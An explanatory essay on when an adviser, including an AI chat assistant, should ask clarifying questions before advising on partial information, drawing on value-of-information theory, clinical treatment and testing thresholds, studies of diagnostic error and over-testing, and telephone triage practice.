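# When an assistant should ask questions before giving advice on partial information

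## Partial information and the choices it leaves an adviser

People who ask for advice usually leave out some relevant facts. They may not know which facts matter, or they may not think to mention them. An adviser has partial information when at least one missing fact about the person or the situation could affect the advice. Doctors have always worked with partial information, and since about 1960 there has also been a mathematical theory of when it is worth finding out more before acting. Designers of AI assistants can now use both doctors' experience and this theory.

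Someone might ask a pharmacist, a doctor or a chat assistant, "I've had a bad headache for three days. Can I take ibuprofen?" For most adults the answer is yes. On its page *Headaches*, Britain's National Health Service recommends ibuprofen or paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for an ordinary headache, and adds that headaches can last several days and mostly go away by themselves.

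But the message leaves a lot out. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* warns that the risk is higher for people who take a blood thinner, a steroid or another drug of the same family. The label also tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking it, and warns especially against using it in the last three months of pregnancy. The NHS page *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* adds that it may be unsuitable for people who have asthma or have had a stomach ulcer or a stroke. Any of these could change the answer from yes to no, or to "check first".

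How the pain began can determine whether someone who asked about a tablet needs to hear about a hospital. The NHS advises calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department if the pain came on suddenly and is extremely severe, or if the person has had a head injury in the last three months.

Other missing facts don't change the advice. The headache may come from stress, bad posture or a cold, and the NHS gives the same self-care advice for all of them. Tablet strength is an in-between case. The NHS limit is six 200 mg tablets or three 400 mg tablets a day, so an adviser who doesn't know the strength can say "no more than 1,200 mg a day" without having to ask. A missing fact is decision-relevant if the best advice depends on it. Most of the skill in handling partial information lies in telling these facts from the other missing ones.

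### Five moves

An adviser who lacks a fact has five moves open.

| Move | Applied to the headache message |
| --- | --- |
| Ask | "Did it come on suddenly? Have you hit your head in the last few months?" |
| Answer on an assumption | "Yes. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food." |
| Give a conditional answer | "Yes, unless you take blood thinners, have kidney disease or an ulcer, or are pregnant." |
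| Consult another source | Look up the person's medicines in their health record |
| Defer | "Let a pharmacist go through your medicines before you take any." |

The second and third choices both rest on the guess that the person is a healthy adult who takes nothing else, but only the conditional answer states it so that the person can check it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a topic and write long answers, sorts their replies to incomplete requests in a similar way: the agent asked, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The last category is hard to interpret because an adviser who saw the gap and judged it harmless may write exactly the same reply as one who never saw it.

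The FDA label shows a problem with conditional answers. Because a printed label can't ask questions, it has to cover every buyer, and it lists more than a dozen conditions under which to avoid the drug or speak to a professional first. That shifts the work onto the reader, who has to get through the list and know how healthy their kidneys are. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe three extremes an AI assistant should avoid: giving a vague or very long answer that covers every possibility, asking so many questions that the person loses interest, and silently filling the gaps with whatever seems likely.

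Consulting another source means going to a collateral source, which is anything other than the person's own account, such as a relative, a record, a test result or a document. AI agents that work on a computer can often do this. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details deliberately removed, notes that an agent can sometimes recover a missing detail by exploring, for instance by listing a folder's contents.

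Deferring is often the cautious choice, but it still delays advice. A person with a sudden, severe headache who spends the evening waiting for a pharmacist's opinion loses time they needed.

An adviser can combine these moves. A single reply to the headache message could ask about the head injury and put the warnings about medicines in an "unless" clause.

### Three kinds of gap

Which move makes sense depends partly on what sort of thing is missing.

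Sometimes the request itself is unclear. Someone who asks "Can I take ibuprofen?" may want to know whether it is safe for them, whether it will work on their kind of headache, or whether they can take it on top of something they have already taken. The person knows which they meant, so a clarifying question will normally settle it.

In other cases the request is clear but a fact about the person is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and explains why the missing fact is the harder problem. An adviser can find the competing readings of an unclear request in its wording, but nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing. The person seldom knows what the adviser lacks, and the adviser can write a confident answer by assuming the fact without saying so. In a longer conversation the damage builds up, because everything said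 afterwards rests on the early guess, which may come to light only in the final advice or not at all.

Missing context and ambiguity can overlap. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They class this as missing context, though one could also call the question ambiguous. They cite an earlier count that found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries.

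The remaining kind of gap is in the adviser's own knowledge. A pharmacist may not remember whether ibuprofen interacts with a rarely used drug. Asking the customer would not help, so the pharmacist needs to look it up. Better training reduces gaps of this kind, but it does not supply facts about the person. Kirchhof and colleagues stress that even a model with enough knowledge to answer any fully stated question would still encounter people who leave things out.

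The person seeking advice may not know the missing fact either, which matters a good deal in medicine. Most people can say whether they have fallen over, but fewer can say how well their kidneys work. When asked for a fact they don't know, people say "I don't know" or, worse, give a confident wrong answer, so the adviser has to consult another source or give advice that holds up whatever the fact turns out to be.

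### What a missing fact is worth

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. An adviser who is unsure of the outcome can still average an action's utility over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. This average is the action's expected utility, and the standard theory of rational choice recommends the action with the highest. For the headache message, the actions include taking ibuprofen, taking paracetamol and going to hospital. The possibilities include an ordinary headache in a healthy adult and, much less often, bleeding inside the skull after a fall.

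A question does nothing for the person directly. It helps by allowing the adviser to choose different actions for different answers. The value of information is therefore how much better the decision is expected to be after learning the fact than before:

$$V(q) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big]\;-\;\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here *q* is the question, *o* its answer, *a* an action and *U* the action's utility to the person. For the first term, the adviser picks the best action for each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. For the second, the adviser picks one action now and keeps to it whatever the answer would have been. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) adds the conversation so far to this formula and uses it as the basis for training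 an assistant that asks people about the pictures they want.

If the best action is the same whatever the answer, as with the question about stress and posture, the first term averages that action's utility over all the answers. This average is the action's expected utility now, so the difference is zero. The difference is never negative, because an adviser can ignore the answer. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state as a basic theorem that if evidence is free and might change the decision, it is strictly better to wait for it.

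The formula leaves out the question cost, which is the time, effort, delay or intrusion a question imposes on the person, or the chance that it makes them give up. The adviser should ask when the value exceeds the question cost. *LHAW* states this rule for AI agents in nearly the same words, and lists it among the things that agents could not yet do reliably when the paper appeared in February 2026.

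Since the formula compares actions, the value of a question depends on which actions are available. The NHS suggests trying paracetamol before ibuprofen, and says it is usually the best painkiller in pregnancy. Once the adviser can suggest paracetamol instead, asking whether the person is pregnant becomes much less valuable, because the adviser can do fairly well without knowing. Asking about a head injury remains almost as valuable as before, because no painkiller is a good response to a bleed. A question's value also depends on the person's purpose. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a request for a picture of a family at breakfast, where the assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, it is probably better to ask about the table.

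Huang and colleagues report figures that give a rough idea of how much missing information matters. They had a language model answer multiple-choice clinical questions from a test called MediQ without letting it ask anything. With only the opening information, it chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the question set. With the full information, it chose correctly in 86% to 91%, so the missing facts raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Because the model was often right without those facts, a correct answer is weak evidence that an adviser knew enough to give it.

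The theory comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), which examined whether to pay for a sample or an experiment before making a decision. Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He objected that the information theory of the day measured only how much uncertainty a message removes, when its value to someone making a decision also depends on what is at stake.

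People seem to follow the theory loosely without having heard of it. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose, on average, by acting now rather than with full information. This equals the value of a question whose answer would settle everything. In the paper's first experiment, 125 participants chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bar had eight drinks, participants were more likely to ask about the customer's preference if the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink than if they could guess the preference. When the bar had four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. They tended to list everything instead, which is sensible because the full list is short.

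In the second experiment, participants read an instruction and rated how likely they would be to ask about it or just act. Some possible mistakes were trivial (opening the wrong kitchen cabinet) and others were serious (taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door). Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any uncertainty, but did not rise further with more uncertainty. More serious mistakes also led to more asking, but the effect was smaller. The experiments did not vary how burdensome asking was, so they test only half of the trade-off.

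### How a chat assistant works

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to produce more text. The model replies to each message the person types, then usually does nothing until the next one. Each reply draws on the conversation so far and on written instructions that the person usually doesn't see. The assistant can therefore use a whole reply to ask a clarifying question, or include the question with an answer. Many assistants can also search the web or open files, so they have some sources besides the person's messages.

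An assistant's instructions come from several parties. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. So a pharmacy chain could tell its assistant always to ask about other medicines, and a search company could tell the same model to answer straight away. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as a chain of command that models should follow even where some people might disagree with the result. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. Working out which actions depend on such assumptions is close to identifying decision-relevant facts, but "as appropriate"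 leaves open how useful a question must be before the assistant should ask it.

After a model has learned from text, developers collect people's judgments of sample replies and adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can find the one fact missing from a reasoning problem, cites earlier findings that this stage tends to make models overconfident, which is a bad trait in an adviser who has to notice what is missing.

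### Medicine as a model, and where it stops fitting

Medicine is probably the best-studied case of advice on partial information. Clinicians have long taken histories, and they have had a formal theory of diagnosis since 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted applied logic, probability and value theory to it in *Science*. Later work turned that theory into probability thresholds for testing and treating. Huang and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between what a clinician knows at the point of care and the evidence needed to decide for a particular patient. Researchers can also use autopsies, incident reports and malpractice claims to review a medical mistake and find the question that nobody asked.

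However, a clinic differs from a chat window in ways that affect the choice of move. A clinician can examine the patient, and several of the NHS danger signs for headache are ones another person can see or test for, such as drowsiness, confusion, or a rash that stays visible when pressed with a glass. A chat assistant has only typed messages, so it has to ask about these signs, and a confused person can't reliably report their own confusion. A clinician can also arrange to see the patient again, which makes deferring much safer than it is for an assistant that may never hear from the person again. Finally, a clinician owes the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care, and may have to explain in court why there is nothing about a fall in the notes.

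Some of the differences between a chat and a clinic favour the chat. A person who reads "yes, unless you take blood thinners" and does take them can write back within seconds, before swallowing anything. A wrong assumption is therefore easier to correct than it would be in a clinic, where the patient may have gone home. But the answer has to state the assumption, because someone who reads only "yes" can't tell that there is anything to correct.

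The chat user can also leave. A patient who has waited two weeks for an appointment will answer twenty questions, but someone typing about a headache at midnight may close the window at the third question and take the ibuprofen anyway.

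## Judging whether the facts in hand are enough

Doctors can nearly always find out more about a patient but are rarely certain, so they need a way to decide when they know enough to act. The best-known method comes from the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In 1975 they calculated how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they added the option of testing first. Their method applies the value of information to the simplest medical case, with one disease, one treatment and one test.

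### Acting without more information

Suppose a patient may have a disease, and the doctor has to treat or not treat without learning anything more. Let *p* be the probability of the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. *B* and *H* have to be in the same units, such as months of life. Treating gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it does more good than harm when

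$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If *B* is 4 and *H* is 1, this treatment threshold is 20%. A doctor should treat a patient who has a 30% chance of the disease, even though the patient probably doesn't have it, because failing to treat one sick person does as much harm as treating four healthy people.

Real treatment thresholds can be lower still. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on probability for doctors, suggests that the threshold for treating pneumonia caught outside hospital may be under 10%, since antibiotics are fairly safe and work well. The chapter also describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye for the definitive scan. For these patients, many physicians say they would start a blood thinner even at a 5% to 10% chance of a clot.

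The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of this infection, which kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. For adults with HIV, clinicians' treatment threshold was 51.4% for very stable patients and 0% for very unstable ones. The same evidence can therefore justify immediate treatment for a very unstable patient but not for a very stable one.

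### Adding a test

If a test is available, the doctor can treat only the patients who test positive, but some results will be wrong. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of sick people who test positive, and the false-negative rate (FN) is the share who test negative. Specificity (Sp) is the share of well people who test negative, and the false-positive rate (FP) is the share who test positive. The test's own harm, *T*, covers pain, delay and expense. If the "test" is a question, *T* is the harm of asking it.

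Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, compares the average loss from each choice:

| Choice | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Leave untreated | $pB$ |
| Treat at once | $(1-p)H$ |
| Test, and treat if positive | $p \cdot \text{FN} \cdot B + (1-p) \cdot \text{FP} \cdot H + T$ |

A doctor who tests will miss some sick patients, treat some well ones, and impose *T* on everybody. The testing threshold is the probability at which this loss equals the loss from leaving the patient untreated. Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in *p* gives

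$$p_{\text{testing}} = \frac{\text{FP} \cdot H + T}{\text{FP} \cdot H + \text{Se} \cdot B}$$

The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing and treating at once do equally well:

$$p_{\text{test-treatment}} = \frac{\text{Sp} \cdot H - T}{\text{Sp} \cdot H + \text{FN} \cdot B}$$

The doctor should test only if the probability of disease lies between these two figures. If it is lower, the patient needs neither a test nor treatment, and if it is higher, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

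Take the same treatment as before (*B* = 4, *H* = 1) and a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If *T* is 0.05, the testing threshold is (0.2 + 0.05) / (0.2 + 3.6), or 6.6%, and the test-treatment threshold is (0.8 − 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 62.5%. A more burdensome test has a narrower band:

| Harm of the test (*T*) | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
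| 0 | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 6.6% | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 13.2% | 41.7% |
| 0.56 | 20% | 20% |

The band of probabilities in which testing is the best choice disappears when *T*, the loss from the test itself, reaches 0.56. Testing is most useful at the treatment threshold of 20%, where the doctor is most torn. There, treating and not treating both have an average loss of 0.8, and testing cuts this to 0.24 before counting *T*. The difference, 0.56, is the value of the information, so no patient should undergo a test if *T* is greater than that.

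Asking a question imposes little burden, so its band is wide. But the row for *T* = 0 shows that the band has limits even when a question imposes no burden, if the answer can be wrong. If the chance of disease is 3%, a "yes" to a question with this accuracy raises it only to about 12%, which is still too low to treat. If the chance is 80%, a "no" lowers it to 33%, which is still high enough to treat. In both cases the adviser would do the same thing whatever the person said.

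More accurate answers widen the band of probabilities in which a question is worth asking. If people always answered correctly, a question with a penalty of 0.05 would be worth asking between about 1% and 95%. But if an adviser needs six such questions to match the accuracy of the original test, the penalties add up to 0.3, and the band shrinks to between 13.2% and 41.7%.

### How far doctors behave this way

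Doctors rarely do these sums, but their decisions could still follow the same pattern. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. They read about patients who might have a blood clot in the lung, or whose leukaemia might return, and had to decide on treatment with no further test available. The researchers varied the treatment's benefit relative to its harm.

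The physicians responded in the direction the theory predicts. The probability of a lung clot was always 50%, but 98% of the physicians would treat in the standard case and only 39% would when the treatment was riskier. In the leukaemia cases, the share who would treat fell from 88% to 66% to 20% as the balance got worse.

The thresholds did not match the formula. With the published figures for benefit and harm, the formula favoured treatment even in the riskier cases, but most of the physicians declined to treat. They probably considered the harms greater, relative to the benefit, than in the published figures. When they rated benefit and harm themselves in the riskier lung-clot case, the median physician put them about equal. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain the mismatch, because the instructions included the recommended rule.

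That experiment left out testing. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians online cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease, and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or treat it as established. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the Americans switched from ruling it out to testing at a probability of 3.8% and the Swiss at 0.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Americans switched from testing to treating it as established at 76% and the Swiss at 58%, which probably wasn't due to chance.

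The countries differed much more over influenza, where American doctors began testing at 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. Both groups had a wider band for acute coronary syndrome than for influenza, which makes sense because the cost of a test matters less when mistakes are more serious. The researchers couldn't interpret the survey's results for two other conditions, leg clots and urinary infections, perhaps because of poor wording.

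There is also some evidence that doctors consider how hard information is to get. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* reports a higher testing threshold among clinicians seeing patients remotely than the roughly 5% found in the earlier office-based study. Clinicians in the office could get more information by ordering a quick test, while remote patients had to travel to the clinic. According to the formula, the test-treatment threshold should have fallen, but it stayed about the same.

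Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, interviewed nine German general practitioners about 26 of their own patients. The "test" in this study was referral to a heart specialist. The researchers identified 11 influences on the doctors' referral threshold besides the patient's chance of having the disease.

Some of the factors that influence a doctor's decision to refer are legitimate considerations. Referring a patient is harder when the specialist is far away and the doctor has never met them, and doctors with a specialist nearby referred more readily. Other factors have little to do with the patient's interests. One doctor admitted to being quicker to refer a local mayor, because missing something would have been a public disgrace. The same doctor thought that most referrals for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination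 of the heart, were made on Monday mornings, because the waiting room was full and there was little time to ask questions. On a Friday there might be half an hour to talk before deciding.

Nine volunteers' recollections of their own decisions can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest why two competent doctors with the same facts might disagree about whether they know enough.

### Objections and repairs

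One difficulty is that the doctor has to supply *p*. The usual advice is to recall similar patients and work out how many had the disease. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calls this task forbiddingly difficult and the resulting figure "largely guesswork".

De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, compared Swiss and American general practitioners' estimates with probabilities from standard scoring rules. Only 29% of the estimates for appendicitis and 39% of those for streptococcal sore throat were in the right range. Yet the doctors' decisions mostly agreed with the recommendations, with agreement of 0.74 for appendicitis and 0.66 for sore throat (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The appendicitis decisions fitted the scoring rule better than they fitted the doctors' own estimates. It seems that doctors can often recognise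 the right action without estimating the probability accurately.

The doctors' estimates may look poor partly because of the scoring rule. Doctors began investigating appendicitis only when the probability given by the rule reached 52%, and it is hard to believe that they would ignore an even chance of appendicitis. The rule may have overestimated the probability for patients like these, in which case some of the "underestimates" were right.

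Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, infer thresholds from the treatments doctors recommend, so nobody has to state a probability. The method is useful for studying doctors, but a doctor who wants to apply the formula still needs a value for *p*.

The values of *B* and *H* are also a problem, because they depend on which outcomes the doctor counts. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) works through the case of a 66-year-old man who may have prostate cancer. Counting only deaths, the researchers calculate that he should have a biopsy at the slightest suspicion and surgery if the chance of cancer exceeds 21%. They say that no doctor or patient would agree, and take this as evidence against the classic model. But the calculation left out erectile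 dysfunction, which surgery caused in 37% of men. When the researchers counted that harm, the threshold for a biopsy rose from about zero to 21%, so much of the absurdity came from leaving out something patients care about.

People also differ in how much they mind a given harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add this to the formula and correct another fault at the same time. Someone who has had a clot in a vein may take a blood thinner for years to prevent another. If the doctor defines the disease as the next clot, and the benefit as avoiding it, the same event enters the calculation twice. The revised version takes the underlying condition as certain and finds how high the risk of another clot has to be before treatment is worthwhile:

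$$M_t = \frac{v \cdot h}{r}$$

Here *h* is the chance that the treatment causes serious harm, *r* is the fraction of clots it prevents, and *v* is how bad the person considers that harm compared with a clot. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of people. Someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is above 2.5%, while someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad should take it only if their risk is above 5%. If a patient's risk is between those two figures, the decision depends on *v*, which the doctor can learn only by asking.

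A group can also set a threshold by weighing harms directly. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) had postgraduate health students list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly holding back, then divide 100 points among them. The share given to acting wrongly is the threshold, since it equals *H*/(*H* + *B*). For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups' thresholds were between 50% and 53%. When students in the same classes judged descriptions of fictional patients, their decisions implied a threshold of only 36%, meaning they required less proof to treat an individual patient than they did after discussing the harms in general.

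This may be where intuition comes in. Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, emotional kind and a slow, analytical kind. Tsalatsanis and colleagues use regret to represent the fast kind. They ask how much a doctor would regret failing to treat a sick patient (*B*<sub>f</sub>, the felt benefit of treatment) and how much the doctor would regret treating a well one (*H*<sub>f</sub>, the felt harm). For a decision without a test, the treatment threshold becomes

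$$p^{*} = \frac{H}{H+B}\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} \cdot \frac{H_f - B_f}{H}\right]$$

with a maximum of 1. The number *γ* is the weight of intuition. At zero, the formula reduces to the classic one. As *γ* grows, a doctor who feels that the benefit outweighs the harm treats at lower probabilities, and a doctor who feels the opposite holds back for longer. In the 2014 experiment, this version matched the physicians' choices best overall. In the riskier leukaemia case it agreed with 98% of them, against 20% for the classic formula. However, it had an advantage, because the researchers calculated *γ* from each physician's own ratings of regret. The result is good evidence that feelings about harm affect treatment decisions. Whether they should is a separate matter, and the better fit doesn't settle it.

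Boyles and colleagues also point out that patients rarely have just one possible disease. Suppose a doctor would treat tuberculous meningitis at a probability of 2%, and a negative test divides the odds of it by ten. If a patient starts at 20%, a negative result leaves about 2.4%, which is still above the threshold. The doctor should treat either way, so by the threshold rule the test is pointless. But a positive result could allow the doctor to stop treating for other kinds of meningitis, and some tests also detect drug resistance. A confirmed diagnosis may also make the patient more willing to complete a long and unpleasant treatment. The value of a test or question therefore depends on every decision it could change.

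### Stopping too soon

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion before looking for evidence that could overturn it. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) analyses 100 errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety injured the patient, and 33 patients died. Most errors had several causes, including poor teamwork and inefficient procedures, but premature closure was the most common. The doctors generally knew enough medicine but went wrong in putting the facts together.

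In terms of thresholds, this can happen in two ways. A doctor may let a first impression push *p* too high and so treat when a test was still worthwhile, or may never think of the right disease at all. The formulas can't prevent the second error, because a doctor has to think of a disease before comparing its probability with a threshold.

Later studies also found premature closure to be common. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which drew on physicians' reflections about their own cases, places it among the three most common kinds of error. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, physicians often reported it, along with anchoring (clinging to one's first idea). But they were choosing from the researchers' list of ten biases. Faults in gathering data also contributed substantially to the errors.

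*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* has the advantage that researchers could watch the mistakes happen. Interns who anchored on an early idea took longer to reach the diagnosis and were more likely to stop considering alternatives too soon. Interns further into their training year made these errors no less often. Even so, the interns got the diagnosis right in 85% of sessions.

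Studies that start from known errors can't measure how often stopping early is a mistake, because they leave out the doctors who stopped early and were right. There are probably many of them, because doctors learn so much from the history, meaning the patient's own account and answers. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) summarises the classic studies. In 1975 Hampton and colleagues credited the history with 82.5% of diagnoses in 80 British patients, and the physical examination and laboratory tests with 8.75% each. Sandler's 1979 study of 630 patients credited the history with 56%, and a 1992 study by Peterson and colleagues in an American outpatient clinic credited it with 76%. *Clinical Skill* adds an Indian study with a figure of about 79%.

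These numbers are encouraging for an adviser who can only ask questions, but they come from trained doctors talking to patients face to face. The history also wasn't decisive for between a sixth and almost half of the patients. And a doctor who has reached the right diagnosis from the history alone can't yet be sure of it.

It is less clear that asking more questions would make doctors more accurate. The closest evidence concerns thinking longer about the same facts. According to *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, several studies found that going back over a first diagnosis reduced premature closure and improved accuracy, but further analysis does not always help. An extra question might help more than extra thought because it can bring in new information. But it might help very little if a doctor has already settled on a diagnosis and asks only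 questions likely to confirm it.

### Testing too much

The simplest kind of excess is a test that can't change what the doctor does. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a man whose chest pain is so typical of heart disease that he has a 90% chance of having it. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98% and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would treat him even at 76%, so the test wouldn't help them decide whether to treat him.

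Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, found the same pattern in a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. One case was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and signs of a chest infection. The median estimate of the chance of pneumonia was 80%, while published evidence suggested 25% to 42%. After a clear chest X-ray, the median estimate was still 50%, while the evidence suggested 10% to 19%. Even then, 72.5% of the practitioners would have given antibiotics. Nearly all would have given them after a positive X-ray, so for most of the group the X-ray made no difference to treatment.

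Giving the antibiotics may still have been reasonable. If the treatment threshold for pneumonia really is below 10%, the patient's probability of pneumonia remains above it even after a clear X-ray, so the mistake would be ordering the X-ray.

Testing does more harm when a false positive changes the treatment. Another patient in the survey was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine and no pain or difficulty urinating. His chance of a urinary infection was at most 1%, and a positive urine culture would have raised it to no more than 8.3%. The median practitioner estimated it at 80% after a positive culture, and 71% would have prescribed antibiotics. Without the test, most of those practitioners would presumably not have prescribed them.

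The practitioners started with probabilities that were too high, and for some tests they also overestimated how strongly a positive result indicated disease. They treated an abnormal exercise test as if it were about 21 times as likely in people with heart disease as in people without it, when the true ratio was between 2 and 3. Morgan and colleagues also gave them an arithmetic problem about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, but the practitioners' median answer was 95%.

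An adviser who asks about every rare danger can make the same mistake. Suppose a question is as accurate as the test in the worked example, and the disease it screens for affects 1% of the people who ask for help. Out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 with the disease would answer "yes", but so would 198 of the 990 without it. If the adviser sends everyone who says "yes" to hospital, 22 people without the disease go for each person who has it. Asking the question takes only a few seconds, and nearly all the harm comes from acting on the answer.

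In medicine, one result can lead to a series of further procedures. One of the German doctors told Winkler and colleagues about an 82-year-old woman who had to stop twice on the stairs because of chest pain and breathlessness. A specialist examined her arteries and surgeons operated on her heart. She developed heart failure and a severe infection, and six months later she was dead. The doctor was sure she would have lived if she had never seen the specialist, though nobody can know that.

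Doctors are more likely to hear about the cases they miss than about the tests they order unnecessarily. A missed heart attack may come to light in an autopsy or a complaint, while a patient unharmed by an unnecessary test may even be grateful for it. Another of the German doctors had seen a nurse with back pain who wanted a referral to an orthopaedic specialist. The doctor did an electrocardiogram, found a heart attack and got her into an ambulance, but she died. The doctor had made no mistake, but from then on sent patients to hospital on even the slightest suspicion.

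## Choosing which question to ask, and in what order

An adviser who decides to ask questions usually has dozens to choose from and time for only a few. The order also matters, because one answer can make the next question pointless or urgent.

### Starting with an open invitation

Textbooks often describe diagnosis as a series of guesses and tests. In Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, the clinician starts from the main complaint and the patient's age and sex, lists the diseases that could explain them, and then uses questions and an examination to support or refute each one. This account goes back to studies in the 1970s in which doctors thought aloud while interviewing people playing patients. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early and then gathered facts to confirm or refute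 them. Medical students did the same, but the experts stood out for having better hypotheses.

Checklists can improve the hypotheses. In *Use of the International IFOMPT Cervical Framework to inform clinical reasoning*, postgraduate physiotherapy students worked through two cases using a guideline that describes the signs of diseased blood vessels. They formed an average of 4.5 hypotheses per case, 77% of them early in the patient history, and the guideline helped every student consider a blood-vessel problem.

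Real consultations look rather different from the textbook. For *The Phenomenology of the Diagnostic Process* (2017), Donner-Banzhoff, Seidel and colleagues filmed 12 German general practitioners and analysed 134 consultations that called for a diagnosis. In 91% of them, the doctor began with an open prompt and let the patient talk. This phase lasted a median of 34 seconds, and in 57% of cases the doctor ended it by interrupting. The doctors then asked for descriptions, such as exactly where the pain was, and asked routine questions prompted by a symptom, such as whether a patient with diarrhoea had noticed blood, vomiting or fever. They asked questions aimed at a particular disease in only 39% of diagnostic episodes.

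In an average episode, the open phase supplied 31% of the clues in half a minute, while questions about particular diseases supplied 12%. This comparison slightly overstates the open phase's advantage, since whatever comes first will include the main complaint, but the open phase still produced a lot of information for its length.

The two accounts are compatible, because a doctor can have a disease in mind after ten seconds and ask about it later. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues think the doctor should wait, because once closed questions begin, patients mention only what the doctor asks for, and the search narrows to diseases the doctor has already thought of. *Solving the Diagnostic Challenge* (2018) adds that general practice involves so many possible diseases, each so unlikely, that testing for particular ones from the start is unrealistic. The films can't show whether patients would have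 done worse if the doctors had asked their questions in a different order.

Open invitations miss facts that the person doesn't connect with the problem. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, gives the example of a woman who has had a dry cough for six months. An X-ray, blood tests and two trial treatments have not explained it. When the doctor asks whether the cough varies, she says that exercise and cold air make it worse, which she had never thought to mention. This pattern points to asthma.

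### Danger first

In telephone triage, probably the medical work most like a chat, an adviser who can't see the caller decides how urgently they need care. The NHS Pathways system guides call handlers on England's 111 line, many of whom are not clinicians. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, call handlers ask about threats to life early in the call, then about less urgent symptoms. The system works from symptoms and isn't meant to produce a diagnosis.

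The NHS tells users of the online version that the more questions they get, the less serious their problem is likely to be. People with an emergency therefore get help after a few questions, and the people who wait longest are those who can most safely wait.

*ABCD approach at the #7119 center, telephone triage system in Tokyo, Japan* describes how nurses on the city's advice line ask about airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, in that order. They ask all four questions even if an early answer is alarming, and pass the call to the ambulance service if they find a severe abnormality.

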